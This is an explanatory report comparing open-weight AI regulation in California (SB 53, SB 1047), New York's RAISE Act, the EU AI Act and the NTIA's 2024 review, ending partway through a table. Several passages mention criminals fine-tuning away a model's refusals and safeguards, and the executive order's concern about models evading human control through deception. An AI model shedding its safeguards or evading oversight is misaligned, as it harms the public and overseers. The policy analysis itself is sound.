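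Wiener, who had promised to work with the panel, had already introduced SB 53, a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing. After the panel's final report, he added disclosure requirements for developers. The California Governor's Office (2025) described the resulting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as building on the panel's recommendations.

### What SB 53 requires of a developer that publishes weights

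SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It imposes the same duties on developers that publish model weights as on those that sell access, because making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it.

The main duties in SB 53 fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessment. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about the model and reporting serious incidents.

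| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Much the same group as in SB 53 |
| Tests of modified versions | Required before release | Left to the developer's framework | Left to the developer's framework |
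| Ban on release | If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New liability for damages | Yes | No | No |

In the earlier example, a criminal modified a company's $200 million open-weight model to attack an electricity grid. Under SB 1047, the company could have faced a $20 million fine and a claim for the damage if it had been careless. Under SB 53, it could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it had ignored its own framework or misled the public about its tests. The victims could still sue for negligence under ordinary law.

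SB 53 therefore depends heavily on what companies promise. A developer could write a framework that allows it to publish weights even though its safeguards won't survive fine-tuning, as long as it explains its reasoning and follows its own rules. Outsiders would at least know about the weakness before an incident. Casper and colleagues found that developers of open-weight models often publish very little about their safeguards, so this disclosure is a modest but real change.

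The law should have little effect on most people who fine-tune open-weight models, though its wording leaves some doubt. It counts both the original training and later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 total. On a strict reading, a startup that fine-tunes a very large model might therefore count as a frontier developer, but it would avoid the main duties unless it had more than $500 million in revenue. SB 1047 addressed this problem more explicitly, with separate compute and cost thresholds for fine-tuning.

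The coalition did not oppose SB 53 as a group. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. a16z welcomed its provisions for startups but objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI. Meta is one of the few companies that publish weights and have enough revenue to face the law's main duties, so its reaction suggests it finds them acceptable. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, though it had never fully endorsed SB 1047.

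### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its original text was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 because it prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If fine-tuning could remove a dangerous model's safeguards, its developer would have had trouble publishing the weights legally.

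The AI Alliance, the part of the coalition that includes IBM, Meta and Hugging Face, did fight this bill, calling it unworkable and paying for advertisements against it. Trade associations also opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and replace much of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and puts a new office in the state's financial regulator in charge of oversight.

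Leading the Future campaigned against the law's author, Alex Bores, after Hochul had already weakened the bill, so its campaign could not have caused the amendments. It could still punish Bores or discourage other legislators.

### A defeat or a delay?

For disclosure rules, the veto was mostly a delay. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols from 2025, and SB 53 required them to publish similar documents from 2026. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, as SB 1047 would have, and sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 1047 proposed.

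The rules that mattered most to open-weight developers have so far been defeated. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act includes SB 1047's duty to test modified versions or its ban on releasing models that are too dangerous. New York's legislators tried to revive the ban in 2025 but could not get it past the governor, which suggests that Newsom's personal preferences were not the only obstacle.

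Astral Codex Ten reported that some supporters of SB 1047 had warned that the bill was the best deal the industry would ever get, and that its replacement would come from people much more hostile to technology. The analyst Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, suggested trying to agree on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately. Legislators did roughly what Ball proposed, though without mandatory audits, and the industry instead got a better deal by refusing SB 1047.

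The veto had little direct effect on which American models people could download, since SB 1047 covered none of those available in 2024. It also did not guarantee that companies would keep releasing the weights of their best models, and Meta's 2026 flagship was closed.

Martin Casado, the a16z partner who had led much of the campaign, said in December 2024 that he was tired of venture capitalists leading on AI regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). His firm's founders have since become major donors to Leading the Future. The federal law that group promotes could remove the disclosure duties that California and New York preserved after SB 1047 was vetoed, depending on how the law is worded.

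## What did open-source advocates win in the EU AI Act?

Open-source advocates won exemptions in the EU AI Act, but these mostly reduce paperwork and don't apply to the most powerful models. A developer that publishes a smaller model under a free licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and has to publish a summary of its training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's compute threshold, normally get no exemption even if their weights are published.

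Developers of open models probably gained more from a change that also helped closed ones. In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted to require everyone who released a large general model to test it and reduce its risks. The final Act puts those duties only on developers of the most capable models.

### Four versions of the open-source rules

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each settle on their own version. Negotiators from all three bodies then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues.

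| Text | Date | Treatment of open source |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | No exemption, and no rules for models with many uses |
| Council's position | 6 December 2022 | Covered general-purpose systems, including open-source ones |
| Parliament's position | 14 June 2023 | Exempted open-source components, but not foundation models |
| Final agreement | 9 December 2023 | Exempts some open-source systems, and partly exempts open-source models below systemic risk |

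The Commission's proposal regulated AI by use. It set strict rules for tools that sort job applications, for example, and almost none for spam filters. The rules could apply whether a developer charged for its system or gave it away.

The Council adopted its position a week after ChatGPT's public release, going by the date in European Sources Online. The governments wanted some of the high-risk rules to apply to general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes, and their definition expressly included systems released as open-source software. They left the details to later legislation. A provider could avoid these rules by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

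Parliament instead exempted AI components released under free licences unless someone built them into a system that was prohibited, high-risk or subject to transparency duties. But it denied this exemption to "foundation models", its name for large models that others adapt to many tasks. Article 28b of its text would have required their developers to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts, check training data for bias, run a quality-management system and register the model in an EU database. EleutherAI, for example, would have faced these duties for each large model it published.

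### What the open-source groups asked for

Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and EleutherAI wrote their July 2023 paper to EU lawmakers with LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes training data, and Open Future, a European think tank that promotes shared digital resources. According to Open Future's 2023 announcement, the groups wrote it for the trilogues because of Parliament's rules on foundation models. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* argued that the Act might regulate early-stage projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems". The groups supported having an AI Act and made five requests, listed in EleutherAI's copy of *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*.

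| Request | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|
| Define "AI components" | Granted in the preamble, which also counts models as components |
| Protect people who develop components together or post them in public repositories | Partly granted: posting a component doesn't by itself count as making money from it |
| Involve open-source developers in the work of a new AI Office | Partly granted: the Office should consult civil society and other experts |
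| Let researchers run limited tests in real-world conditions | Refused: Article 2(8) keeps such tests outside the research exemption |
| Set proportional rules for foundation models, with separate treatment for open source | Largely granted below systemic risk, refused above it |

The groups did well, but that doesn't prove their paper was responsible. Parliament had exempted open-source components a month before the paper, which asked negotiators to build on that exemption. Some of the groups had also lobbied earlier, including GitHub, whose chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, went to Brussels in February 2023 to ask for an exemption for open-source developers. The paper also pointed to other EU policies that already made allowances for open source, which suggests that some exemption was likely anyway.

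The open-source groups' request on foundation models is the one most likely to have made a difference, since neither the Council nor Parliament had offered separate rules for open models. But by the time negotiators settled this point, the groups were no longer the only ones asking for lighter treatment.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

Mistral, a Paris startup founded in April 2023, and the German company Aleph Alpha wanted a much broader change, in which the EU would regulate uses of AI but not the underlying models. They argued that heavy rules would stop European companies from catching up with American ones. Mistral had published the weights of its first model in September 2023. Aleph Alpha's main models were closed, so an open-source exemption would have done little for it.

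Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. President Emmanuel Macron's government saw Mistral as a national champion, and the German government saw Aleph Alpha the same way.

On 10 November 2023 a negotiating session broke down because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. About a week later the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first.

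France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country, of any size, to block the Act in the Council. The Council passes most laws by a qualified majority, and governments can block a law if at least four of them, representing more than 35% of the EU's population, refuse to support it. The three countries had about 211 million of the EU's 449 million people, or 47%.

Parliament's negotiators insisted on some rules for models, so the December agreement put light duties on all developers of general-purpose models. It partly exempted open-source developers from those duties and required testing and risk reduction only for models with systemic risk. Two days later, Macron still complained that Europe was regulating things it would no longer invent.

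The three governments probably did more than the open-source groups to reduce the duties on ordinary models, because they could have blocked the law. But they wanted to protect European companies, whether or not those companies published weights. The open-source groups have a better claim to credit for the exemption itself, although France would also have wanted something that suited Mistral.

In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral released a closed flagship model and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of Parliament felt misled about Mistral as a European champion. Mistral has since published many other models, so its interest in open weights was real, but it had never promised to publish all its models.

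### A different alliance from California's

In California, a16z, Y Combinator and Meta campaigned publicly to stop SB 1047, while Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face initially asked for amendments. In Brussels, groups seeking amendments organised the most visible open-source effort, and none of the six signatories was an investment firm. Commercial interests were still present, since Microsoft owned GitHub and Hugging Face was a startup with investors.

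American venture capitalists had much less influence in Brussels, but business opposition was strong. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, mostly from European companies, attacked Parliament's text in an open letter that Yann LeCun of Meta also signed. The business campaign got most of its power from governments that were writing the law. Opponents in Sacramento had to persuade one governor, while France could bargain for Mistral in the negotiations but had to accept a compromise that most other governments could support.

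The open-source groups could also ask for an exemption without trying to defeat the Act, because most of it did not concern them. SB 1047 dealt almost entirely with powerful models, so its opponents had less room to compromise.

### Article 2(12): open-source systems

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which needs further parts, such as a user interface. Article 2(12) of the text adopted by the Council of the European Union exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited under Article 5, or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50.

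The open-source exemption is much less generous than it looks, because its exceptions cover nearly everything the Act requires of systems. An open-source tool for screening job applicants would still be high-risk, and an open-source chatbot still has to tell users they are talking to a machine. A free spam filter would benefit, but even a commercial one has almost no duties. The main remaining duty is for providers to encourage AI literacy among their staff, and lawmakers weakened it in 2026. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited".

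The Act also excludes systems and models made solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)) and work on a model before its release (Article 2(8)). These exclusions may matter more to academics than Article 2(12), but they don't help a developer that publishes a model for general use.

### Articles 53 and 54: open-source models

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out:

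- prepare technical documentation about the model, its training and its test results, and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of copyright holders to refuse text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data.

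Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from the two documentation duties. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use the model, and the licence must let people access, use, modify and share it.

According to the Act's preamble, the copyright and training-data duties remain because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. The preamble's numbered paragraphs, called recitals, guide how courts read the articles but create no duties themselves.

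Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, but makes an exception for open-source models (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54*). The exception matters most to American and Chinese developers. It also leaves the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, without a designated local contact when a foreign developer publishes an open-source model.

### Which licences count, and when is a free model monetised?

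Recital 102 accepts licences that require users to credit the original developer or share their versions on similar terms, as open-source software licences have long done. Recital 103 excludes components from the open-source exemptions if they are sold or "otherwise monetised", including through paid technical support, a software platform or the use of personal data. Transactions between very small businesses are an exception.

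A literal reading would exclude much of the open-source industry, because IBM and Mistral sell services around models they also give away. But under the Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, optional paid support doesn't count as monetisation if people can get and fully use the model without it. Requiring people to buy support to get access does count, as does charging companies for a model that academics can use for free.

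The guidelines also reject licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require very large companies to ask for separate permission. Developers may include narrow safety restrictions if these are proportionate and apply equally to everyone. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Courts will have the final say, and a strict judge could rely on the recital's wording about paid support.

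### Who becomes a provider by modifying a model?

The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, and its developer as a provider, if training takes more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a way to identify such models, so a model above the threshold could still fall outside the category if it only did one narrow task.

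Someone who fine-tunes a model normally becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for one without. Anyone who becomes a provider this way has to document their own changes but doesn't have to redo the original developer's work.

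The rule exempts most fine-tuners from provider duties, but it produces odd results because the limit depends on how much compute was used to train the original model. The medical startup in the SB 1047 example spent $1 million on 10^24 operations. If it had adapted a model trained with 10^26 operations, it would have used 1% of the original compute and would have no duties as a model provider. If the original had taken 5 × 10^23 operations, the startup would have used twice the original compute and become a provider. It could exceed the limit on that smaller model by spending about $170,000.

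Neither result is a good indicator of danger. Like SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning, the EU rule for people who modify models puts no duties on someone who only removes a model's refusals.

### Where the exemption ends

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as the number of users, the data it was trained on and the tools it can use.

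The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. According to Recital 112, early notice is especially important when a developer plans an open release, because "necessary measures to ensure compliance" may be harder to carry out afterwards.

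Article 55 requires these developers to test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Recital 110 lists a model's release strategy and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the things that affect systemic risk, so a developer must consider how publishing the weights affects that risk. But the Act does not automatically ban publishing weights, even for the largest models.

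Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in 2024, took nearly four times as many operations as the EU's threshold, but fewer than SB 1047's. Because Meta released the model before the EU duties began in August 2025, the company has until August 2027 to comply.

### Three examples

Suppose a startup trains a model with 8 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six times the product of these numbers, or 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is above the threshold for a general-purpose model and about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold. If the startup publishes the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with its weights, architecture and instructions, it can use both exemptions. It still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and has to cooperate with regulators.

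If the startup had used only 1 trillion tokens, the estimate would fall to 4.8 × 10^22 operations. The model would then probably not count as general-purpose, so the startup would not need the exemption in Article 53(2).

Suppose an American company trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Anyone can download the model for free, but a business with more than 700 million monthly users has to ask for permission, as under Meta's Llama licences. Although this condition affects only a handful of companies, under the guidelines the developer loses the exemption for the entire model.

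The company then has to document the model for regulators and for the businesses that build on it, and appoint a European representative. It doesn't have to carry out the systemic-risk assessment. A company that could afford to train the model can manage this expense, and could avoid it by dropping the condition.

Llama 4's licence gives no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. A developer that clearly keeps its model off the EU market may not count as its provider there. In that case, the guidelines give the provider's duties to another company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU. A restriction meant to keep the developer outside EU law can therefore leave a much smaller company responsible for documenting a model it didn't train.

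The company in the earlier SB 1047 example spent $200 million to train an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations. That is 20 times the EU threshold, so a free licence would not exempt the model. The company would have to notify the Commission, prepare all the documentation, test the model and reduce its risks before and after release.

If a criminal then removed the model's refusals and used it to attack an electricity grid, the company would have to report the incident. The AI Office could ask whether the company's tests had covered modified versions and whether its safeguards were reasonable for a model that anyone could alter. If they weren't, the company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum would be €150 million, compared with $20 million for a first violation under SB 1047.

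SB 1047 would have allowed courts to award damages to victims. The AI Act gives them no claim for damages, so they would have to use ordinary liability law. The company could face a larger fine in Europe than in California, but its total risk would be smaller than it might have been under SB 1047.

| Duty | Small model, free licence | Restricted licence | Very large open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
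| Documentation for regulators and downstream companies | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is foreign | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing and reduction of systemic risk | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

### The code of practice and Meta's refusal

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consultations with companies and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

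*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the general-purpose code. IBM and Aleph Alpha also signed. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories in August 2025, although Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models.

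Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The refusal divided the coalition, since IBM, Microsoft and Mistral, which also publish weights, accepted the code.

Signing changes little for most developers of open-weight models, but the safety chapter is more demanding. Its signatories decide before release whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and their safeguards should withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. Since no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, a developer of open weights would need to show that its model was not dangerous enough to require one, which is close to the test SB 1047 would have applied.

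The code requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, and it doesn't require this protection for a model less capable than one already available for download. The code was evidently written in the expectation that some models with systemic risk would have public weights.

Meta still has to comply with the AI Act even though it refused to sign the code of practice. Under Article 53(4), a company that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It can design its own method, but it can't rely on the code if the Commission questions its compliance. Meta released its open-weight model Muse Glimmer eight days after enforcement began, so it may soon have to defend its method if it offers the model in Europe.

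### What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Such an order would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

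Within a month of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published training-data summaries nor taken part in its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Other requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives 24 August.

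The Commission has not identified the recipients, so outsiders can't tell how many publish weights, though at least one probably does. Publishing the missing training-data summaries is one of the two main duties that a free licence does not remove, and many companies publish weights without explaining where their data came from. These requests are far from a finding that anyone broke the law.

The companies publicly named so far mostly sell closed models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This fits the advice of Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The AI Office has yet to show publicly how it will treat a powerful open-weight model.

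Limited resources may restrict enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A small team can read documents from many developers but can properly test only a few models. Foreign developers of open models are especially hard to pursue if they have no European representative, office or income.

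### The 2026 Omnibus

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a package known as the Digital Omnibus. It postponed most high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028 but did not change Articles 2(12), 53 or 54 (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), so open-source developers neither gained nor lost exemptions for their models.

The Omnibus may help Meta by removing the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. This makes it less likely that a company will have to follow a code it refused to sign. The Commission still assesses whether the code is adequate, and signatories can still rely on it.

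The Omnibus also added a ban that covers open-source systems, because the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) doesn't apply to prohibited systems. From 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system designed to create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban extends to systems that can foreseeably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification", if they lack reasonable safeguards.

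How the ban affects developers of open image generators depends heavily on what counts as a significant modification. A developer clearly needs safeguards if a simple prompt produces the banned images, but has a better defence if someone must first fine-tune the model on photographs of a particular person. Under the preamble, regulators should consider open release when deciding what corrections are reasonable. It is also uncertain how the ban applies to someone who publishes only weights, because the Act treats a model without an interface as a component, not a system.

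The ban targets a specific abuse, as Andrew Ng and other opponents of SB 1047 had wanted, but it imposes obligations on developers as well as abusers.

When the high-risk rules begin, Article 25(4) will require a company selling a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers of models and other components. Developers of free components are exempt, but the exemption excludes general-purpose models, and the Omnibus kept this wording. A European hospital supplier that downloads Qwen might therefore need an agreement with Alibaba, even though the licence already lets it use the model without asking anyone.

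### How much are the exemptions worth?

The open-source exemptions are least useful to the developers who inspired them. EleutherAI publishes its training data and code, so it can easily write a training-data summary and would have little trouble documenting its models for regulators. inno3, a French open-source consultancy, calls the exclusion of open systems "largely formal" because the copyright and training-data duties remain. That description slightly understates the exclusion's value to a volunteer group with no lawyers, for which even a short set of forms can be a burden.

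Companies that publish weights but keep their data secret have a different complaint. Article 53(2) exempts them from writing technical documentation but still requires a summary of their training data. They would probably prefer the reverse, because a detailed summary could help copyright holders sue them.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must also publish information about the model's architecture and usage. This information is available to everyone, but regulators lose the right under Article 53(1)(a) to request details such as test results, which developers of open models might not otherwise publish.

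The exemptions are more useful to foreign developers that can train strong models efficiently. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which activates about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same method as before, that comes to an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the systemic-risk threshold, although later training adds to the total. Because DeepSeek released R1 under a free licence, it can publish such a model in Europe without technical documentation, a safety assessment or a local representative. It would lose these exemptions if the Commission found that DeepSeek monetises the model or designated the model as a systemic risk.

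This makes the Commission's power to designate smaller models more important than the wording of the open-source exemption. The Act provides for updating the compute threshold and adding tests of what models can do. If the Commission waits for developers to cross 10^25 operations, an efficient open-weight model could become dangerous while its developer still qualifies for lighter duties. If the Commission designates the model after publication, the developer will have to assess and reduce risks in copies it can no longer change.

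## Why did the NTIA advise against restrictions in 2024?

In 2024 the NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for the time being, collect better evidence and prepare to act on it. In 2025 federal officials left open weights unrestricted but followed only some of the other advice.

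### The order and the consultation

Section 4.6 of President Biden's executive order on AI, issued October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, and on policy options for them. The order assigned this work to NTIA, which is part of the department.

The order covered only "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model needed at least tens of billions of weights, broad training data and many possible uses. It also had to be very good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards could still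 meet the definition.

Read strictly, this definition may not have covered any open-weight model in 2024, since NTIA found no model that gave more help with such weapons than the internet did. In practice, NTIA applied the definition largely by size, excluding models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The exclusion mattered because smaller models caused the best-documented harm.

The NTIA opened its consultation on February 21, 2024, and closed it on March 27 (NTIA, 2024). Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to the short comment period. The NTIA counted 332 written comments, though the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362.

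Many coalition members submitted comments, including Meta, IBM, a16z, Hugging Face, GitHub, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Databricks. So did Google, OpenAI, researchers from Stanford and Princeton, and civil liberties groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Policy were among those more worried about misuse. The NTIA asked about 50 questions, but most commenters answered only one or two. Most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the outcome, and few ordinary consumers replied, so the comments are a poor guide to public opinion.

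### A strict version of marginal risk

The Stanford and Princeton researchers asked NTIA to judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, in comments that Stanford HAI (2024) published. NTIA agreed but set three conditions. A risk counted as marginal only if:

1. it was greater with open weights than with closed ones;
2. it was greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from technologies other than AI;
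3. future models would add it to the risk from weights that were already public.

NTIA included the third condition because nobody can recall published weights.

It is hard for a risk to meet all three conditions. Suppose a criminal uses a large open-weight model to write phishing emails. If a closed model would write them just as readily, the risk fails the first condition. If a small model could also write them, the risk fails the second. If an equally good large model is already available for download, the risk from the next release fails the third. NTIA saw that developers could misuse this reasoning and warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

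The conditions also created a timing problem, because researchers mostly study models that are already public, while the decision about restrictions concerns unreleased ones. NTIA acknowledged that evidence for a restriction might therefore appear only after developers had released the dangerous models. With this method, NTIA was likely to find the evidence insufficient whether or not future models turned out to be dangerous.

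### What NTIA found in each area

| Area | Added risk that NTIA considered | Its finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Non-experts get expert help, which fine-tuning could improve | No existing model helped more than the internet, but future ones might |
| Cyberattacks | Phishing, malware and automated searches for flaws | Unclear, with phishing perhaps the largest risk in the near term |
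| Foreign rivals | Foreign militaries use American models and avoid the effect of chip controls | Unknown |
| Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent | Cheap mass production, with no company able to block it | Greater than with closed models or older tools |
| Political deepfakes | More people can make convincing fakes | Probably not much greater than with closed models |
| Disinformation | Cheaper and better-targeted campaigns | Disputed, because distribution may matter more than production |
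| Competition | A few companies keep control behind an appearance of openness | Open weights help companies that build on models, but probably do little about concentration among those that train them |

NTIA noted that information may not be the main obstacle to making biological weapons, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It also cited a warning from Johns Hopkins about Evo, an open-weight model for designing DNA and proteins. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, but the example showed that leaving dangerous material out of the training data is not a reliable safeguard if others can add it later.

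NTIA's firmest finding of marginal risk concerned sexual images. The agency cited Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator that people had used to make abusive images of children. That model has 860 million weights, less than a tenth of NTIA's cut-off. NTIA therefore treated this harm as a reason to be careful about restricting large models, since the restriction would not cover the models used to make such images.

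The coalition would have liked the competition section of NTIA's report least. NTIA noted that the government had sought $2.6 billion over six years for a national AI research resource, while Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024 alone. It also warned that a company might publish a model to make its own technology the standard and to benefit from outsiders' unpaid work. Zuckerberg had given similar reasons in favour of publishing Llama.

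NTIA did not analyse the third danger in the order, models evading human control. In an endnote it called the risk speculative, because the AI agents of the time could not reliably carry out complex, open-ended tasks. The agency could not tell whether the benefits of open weights exceeded the risks, overall or within any one area.

### Three options

NTIA considered three policies. The first was to restrict the weights of certain classes of model through bans, export controls, licences or staged releases. This could make it harder for terrorists and foreign governments to adapt American models. But it could slow safety research and push investment abroad, and it would achieve little if other countries let their developers publish model weights.

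At the other extreme, the government could accept open weights or promote them, for example with subsidies. This would put the least burden on developers, but NTIA feared it would leave officials unable to understand new risks or prepare for them.

NTIA chose the remaining option, monitoring the models and building the ability to respond. It admitted that monitoring would be expensive, could burden small companies and might waste money if officials did it badly.

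NTIA advised against restrictions only "at this time" and wanted to keep the option of restricting some future models. Its press release was less careful, with the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation" and monitoring in second place (NTIA, 2024). The Open Technology Institute, which had argued for openness in the consultation, welcomed the report the same day (New America, *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy*, 2024).

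The monitoring had three parts:

- **Collecting evidence.** Agencies would do their own research, fund outside researchers and encourage audits, or compel them where the law allowed. NTIA particularly wanted audits of closed models that were ahead of the open ones, because their abilities would probably appear in open-weight models later.
- **Evaluating it.** Officials would measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones. They would look at more than size and training compute, including the data a model had learned from, how many people used it and what it could do in tests.
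- **Acting on it.** The government could restrict access to a model or order hosting sites not to carry it. It could also leave the model alone and, for example, control the sale of dangerous materials or improve email filters against phishing.

The NTIA conceded that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The agency's case for waiting therefore depended on officials building that capacity before more dangerous models arrived.

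### What would justify restrictions?

NTIA wanted agencies to keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones, with at least one indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses for each. Officials would consider intervening once a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. NTIA did not single out one event that should trigger restrictions.

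An appendix shows how this might work for a weapon made with a model's help. It uses two indicators, the expertise a person would still need and how easily they could buy the materials. For each combination it lists possible responses, and this table shows when restricting model access, including open weights, is one of them:

| Where the maker can get materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or specialised bachelor's degree | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
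|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Yes, the only response listed | Yes, the only response listed | No | No |

If a model enabled hobbyists to make a weapon, officials would consider restricting access to the model, no matter how tightly the law controlled the materials. If it enabled only people with doctorates to make one, officials would look at other measures or do nothing. NTIA stressed that these thresholds were examples and that specialists should set the real ones.

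The evidence has changed considerably since 2024:

| What NTIA wanted officials to watch | Position in 2024 | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How far open models lag behind closed ones | Commenters' estimates ran from six months to a year and a half | Four to seven months, by the main estimates |
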